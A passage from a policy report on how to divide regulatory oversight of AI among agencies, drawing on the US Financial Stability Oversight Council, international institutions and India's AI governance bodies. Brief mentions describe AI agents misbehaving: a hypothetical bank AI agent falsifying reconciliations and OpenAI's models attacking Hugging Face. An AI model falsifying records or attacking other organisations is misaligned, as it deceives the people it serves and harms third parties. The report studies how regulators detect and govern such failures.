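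Overlapping authority can be useful when agencies have different aims. The legal scholar Todd Aagaard studied the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, and found that they managed their overlap in ways that made regulation work better. Both agencies have rules on preventing major leaks at chemical plants. OSHA's rules protect the workers and the EPA's protect people living nearby, and a company can use the same hazard analysis for both. Freeman and Rossi likewise argue that coordination can preserve the benefits of overlapping authority.

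For misalignment, duplication is most useful in detection and testing, especially if the agencies use different methods. A banking regulator that compares an agent's entries with a payment network's records might catch a fault that the owner's laboratory tests missed. Duplication is mostly wasteful when agencies demand the same report in different formats or write separate rules for the same training run. A second test also adds little if it relies on the same assumptions as the first, which was part of the problem with Japan's nuclear regulators.

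### Lessons from international institutions

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to compare a single international AI body with a collection of separate ones. Some of its six criteria for comparing them apply better than others within a single country.

| Criterion | What the international cases suggest | Within one country |
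|---|---|---|
| Political power | Favours centralising: environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with World Trade Organization rules | Partly applies: a strong owner could influence other regulators, but the legislature controls its powers |
| Efficiency and participation | Favours centralising: hundreds of environmental agreements impose heavy costs on the countries that take part | Applies: agencies compete for the same specialists, and small campaign groups cannot answer every consultation |
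| Slowness and brittleness | Counts against centralising: 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947, but 125 parties took 91 months in a later round | Brittleness applies; slowness applies less, because a legislature does not need everyone's consent |
| Breadth against depth | Counts against centralising: negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join | Mostly does not apply, because companies cannot opt out of a law |
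| Forum shopping | Depends on design: campaigners left a slow UN forum and won a landmine ban elsewhere | Applies wherever companies can influence which regulator they get |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design: a treaty to protect the ozone layer encouraged the use of gases that warm the climate | Applies, but a government can settle conflicts between its own agencies |

When a government relies on voluntary promises, it again has to choose between signing up more companies and asking more of each. The White House Accord attracted six large companies partly because it contained little that they could not accept. A statute could require more without losing any of them, unless a company moved its training abroad.

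Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give a favourable answer. In 2007 the US mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal status so that the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency, would supervise it. The office had a reason to attract companies because it depended on fees from those it supervised. Within a year Countrywide was in serious trouble and had agreed to a takeover. An AI company could try something similar by presenting a product as general software instead of a medical device. It would gain less under the mixed design, because the same owner would still be responsible for the underlying model.

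Supporters of a single owner should worry most about brittleness. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it might block better efforts even if it achieved nothing itself. They recommend watching whether separate institutions contradict each other, and whether they cooperate and fill gaps without being told to. A government could monitor this by counting the unclaimed cases in the shared database and the days each one waited. If sector regulators already picked up nearly every case, the owner could remain small.

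### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

The closest American precedent for combining one owner with sector regulators is the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Dodd-Frank Act created in 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its ten voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the FDIC. Each agency still regulates its own field, while the council looks for risks to the whole financial system. The council can also put a large financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, decide that the company's failure could threaten the system.

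The council's other powers vary in strength. It can recommend stricter standards for a financial activity, and the responsible regulator must adopt them, adopt similar ones, or explain within 90 days why it won't, according to *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. If a company has no regulator, the council must recommend legislation to Congress. If agencies cannot agree on who supervises a major payment or clearing system, the council decides, according to the text on govinfo. This power to settle disputes is a good model for choosing an owner when several agencies claim the same AI case.

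The procedure for most other disputes over jurisdiction is weak. An agency must give the others at least 14 days' notice before it asks the council for help, and the council then only has to respond "within a reasonable time", according to govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The council needs a two-thirds vote to make a recommendation, which the agencies can ignore. OpenAI's models finished attacking Hugging Face in much less than 14 days.

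The council used its main power on four companies, all in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital. GE Capital sold most of its business and left federal supervision in 2016, which was arguably a success because the company had become less dangerous. That year a federal judge overturned MetLife's designation, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. It has not designated a company in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

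In July 2026 the inspectors general of the financial agencies reported that the council's designations committee had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council told them it had not selected any company for designation. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) accepted that other committees were watching for risks and suggested changing the charter to require fewer meetings. That is a reasonable way to avoid pointless meetings, but it doesn't show whether the council was right to select no companies.

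Pressure on existing regulators has sometimes worked better. In August 2012 the SEC dropped a plan to make money market funds safer because most of its commissioners opposed it. In November the council published draft recommendations that could have forced the SEC to adopt new rules or explain its refusal. The SEC resumed work and adopted its own reforms in 2014. Those reforms did not solve the problem, and the Federal Reserve had to support the funds again in March 2020.

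The council has since shifted its emphasis towards growth, and the U.S. Treasury planned for the council's committees and working groups to reflect economic growth and economic security in 2026. In March the members voted unanimously to propose largely restoring their 2019 guidance on designating companies, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains. That guidance focuses on risky activities across the market and makes it very hard to designate a single company. Regulating activities has the advantage of treating competitors alike, but it is less useful when one company is the source of the danger. The members were still working on the guidance in July, when they also heard from their AI working group, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). In September they approved a budget of $9.3 million for fiscal 2027, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on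 Q3 Monitoring* (2026).

Govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires the council to report and testify to Congress every year, so Congress can at least ask why it has not acted. But the council's record is a reason not to make an AI owner wait for a vote. Each member has its own field to protect, and doing nothing rarely causes immediate trouble. A safer law would place every developer under the owner automatically once the developer passed a threshold, such as an amount of computing power used for training. A council could still settle disputes about individual cases.

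### India's division of roles

India has adopted parts of the mixed design, but without an owner. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which the government published in November, proposes an AI Governance Group to oversee strategy, an expert committee to advise it, and an AI Safety Institute for technical checks and research. Sector regulators would keep their enforcement powers, and the institute would supply safety expertise, according to Vikaspedia's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. An official explainer, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), describes the approach as putting "innovation over restraint".

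*India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026) reports that the government's principal scientific adviser published a white paper in January 2026 with plans for a national database of AI incidents, including safety failures and security breaches. Together, the database and the safety institute would give India two of the five parts described above, shared records and technical help.

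The group the government actually formed, the AI Governance and Economic Group, coordinates policy across ministries, studies AI's effects on jobs and sorts uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer. The government left out the central bank and the regulators for securities, telecoms, competition and data protection, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. This omission is strange because these bodies would enforce most decisions about AI. If the Reserve Bank of India discovered that a bank's AI agent was falsifying reconciliations, it could act against the bank, but it would have no seat in the group where ministries might discuss the model.

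*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that in April the group was preparing to press for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models. The government had maintained that it did not yet need an AI law covering every sector, but on 23 October the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said AI's risks now warranted one (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). Vaishnaw had promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

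A new law could make the safety institute or another body responsible for models, but India would have less power over training than the United States does because most frontier developers train their models abroad. An Indian owner could restrict access to the Indian market but could not easily inspect a training run in California. It would depend on foreign regulators for early warnings about unreleased models, and the referral rules would have to work between countries as well as between agencies.
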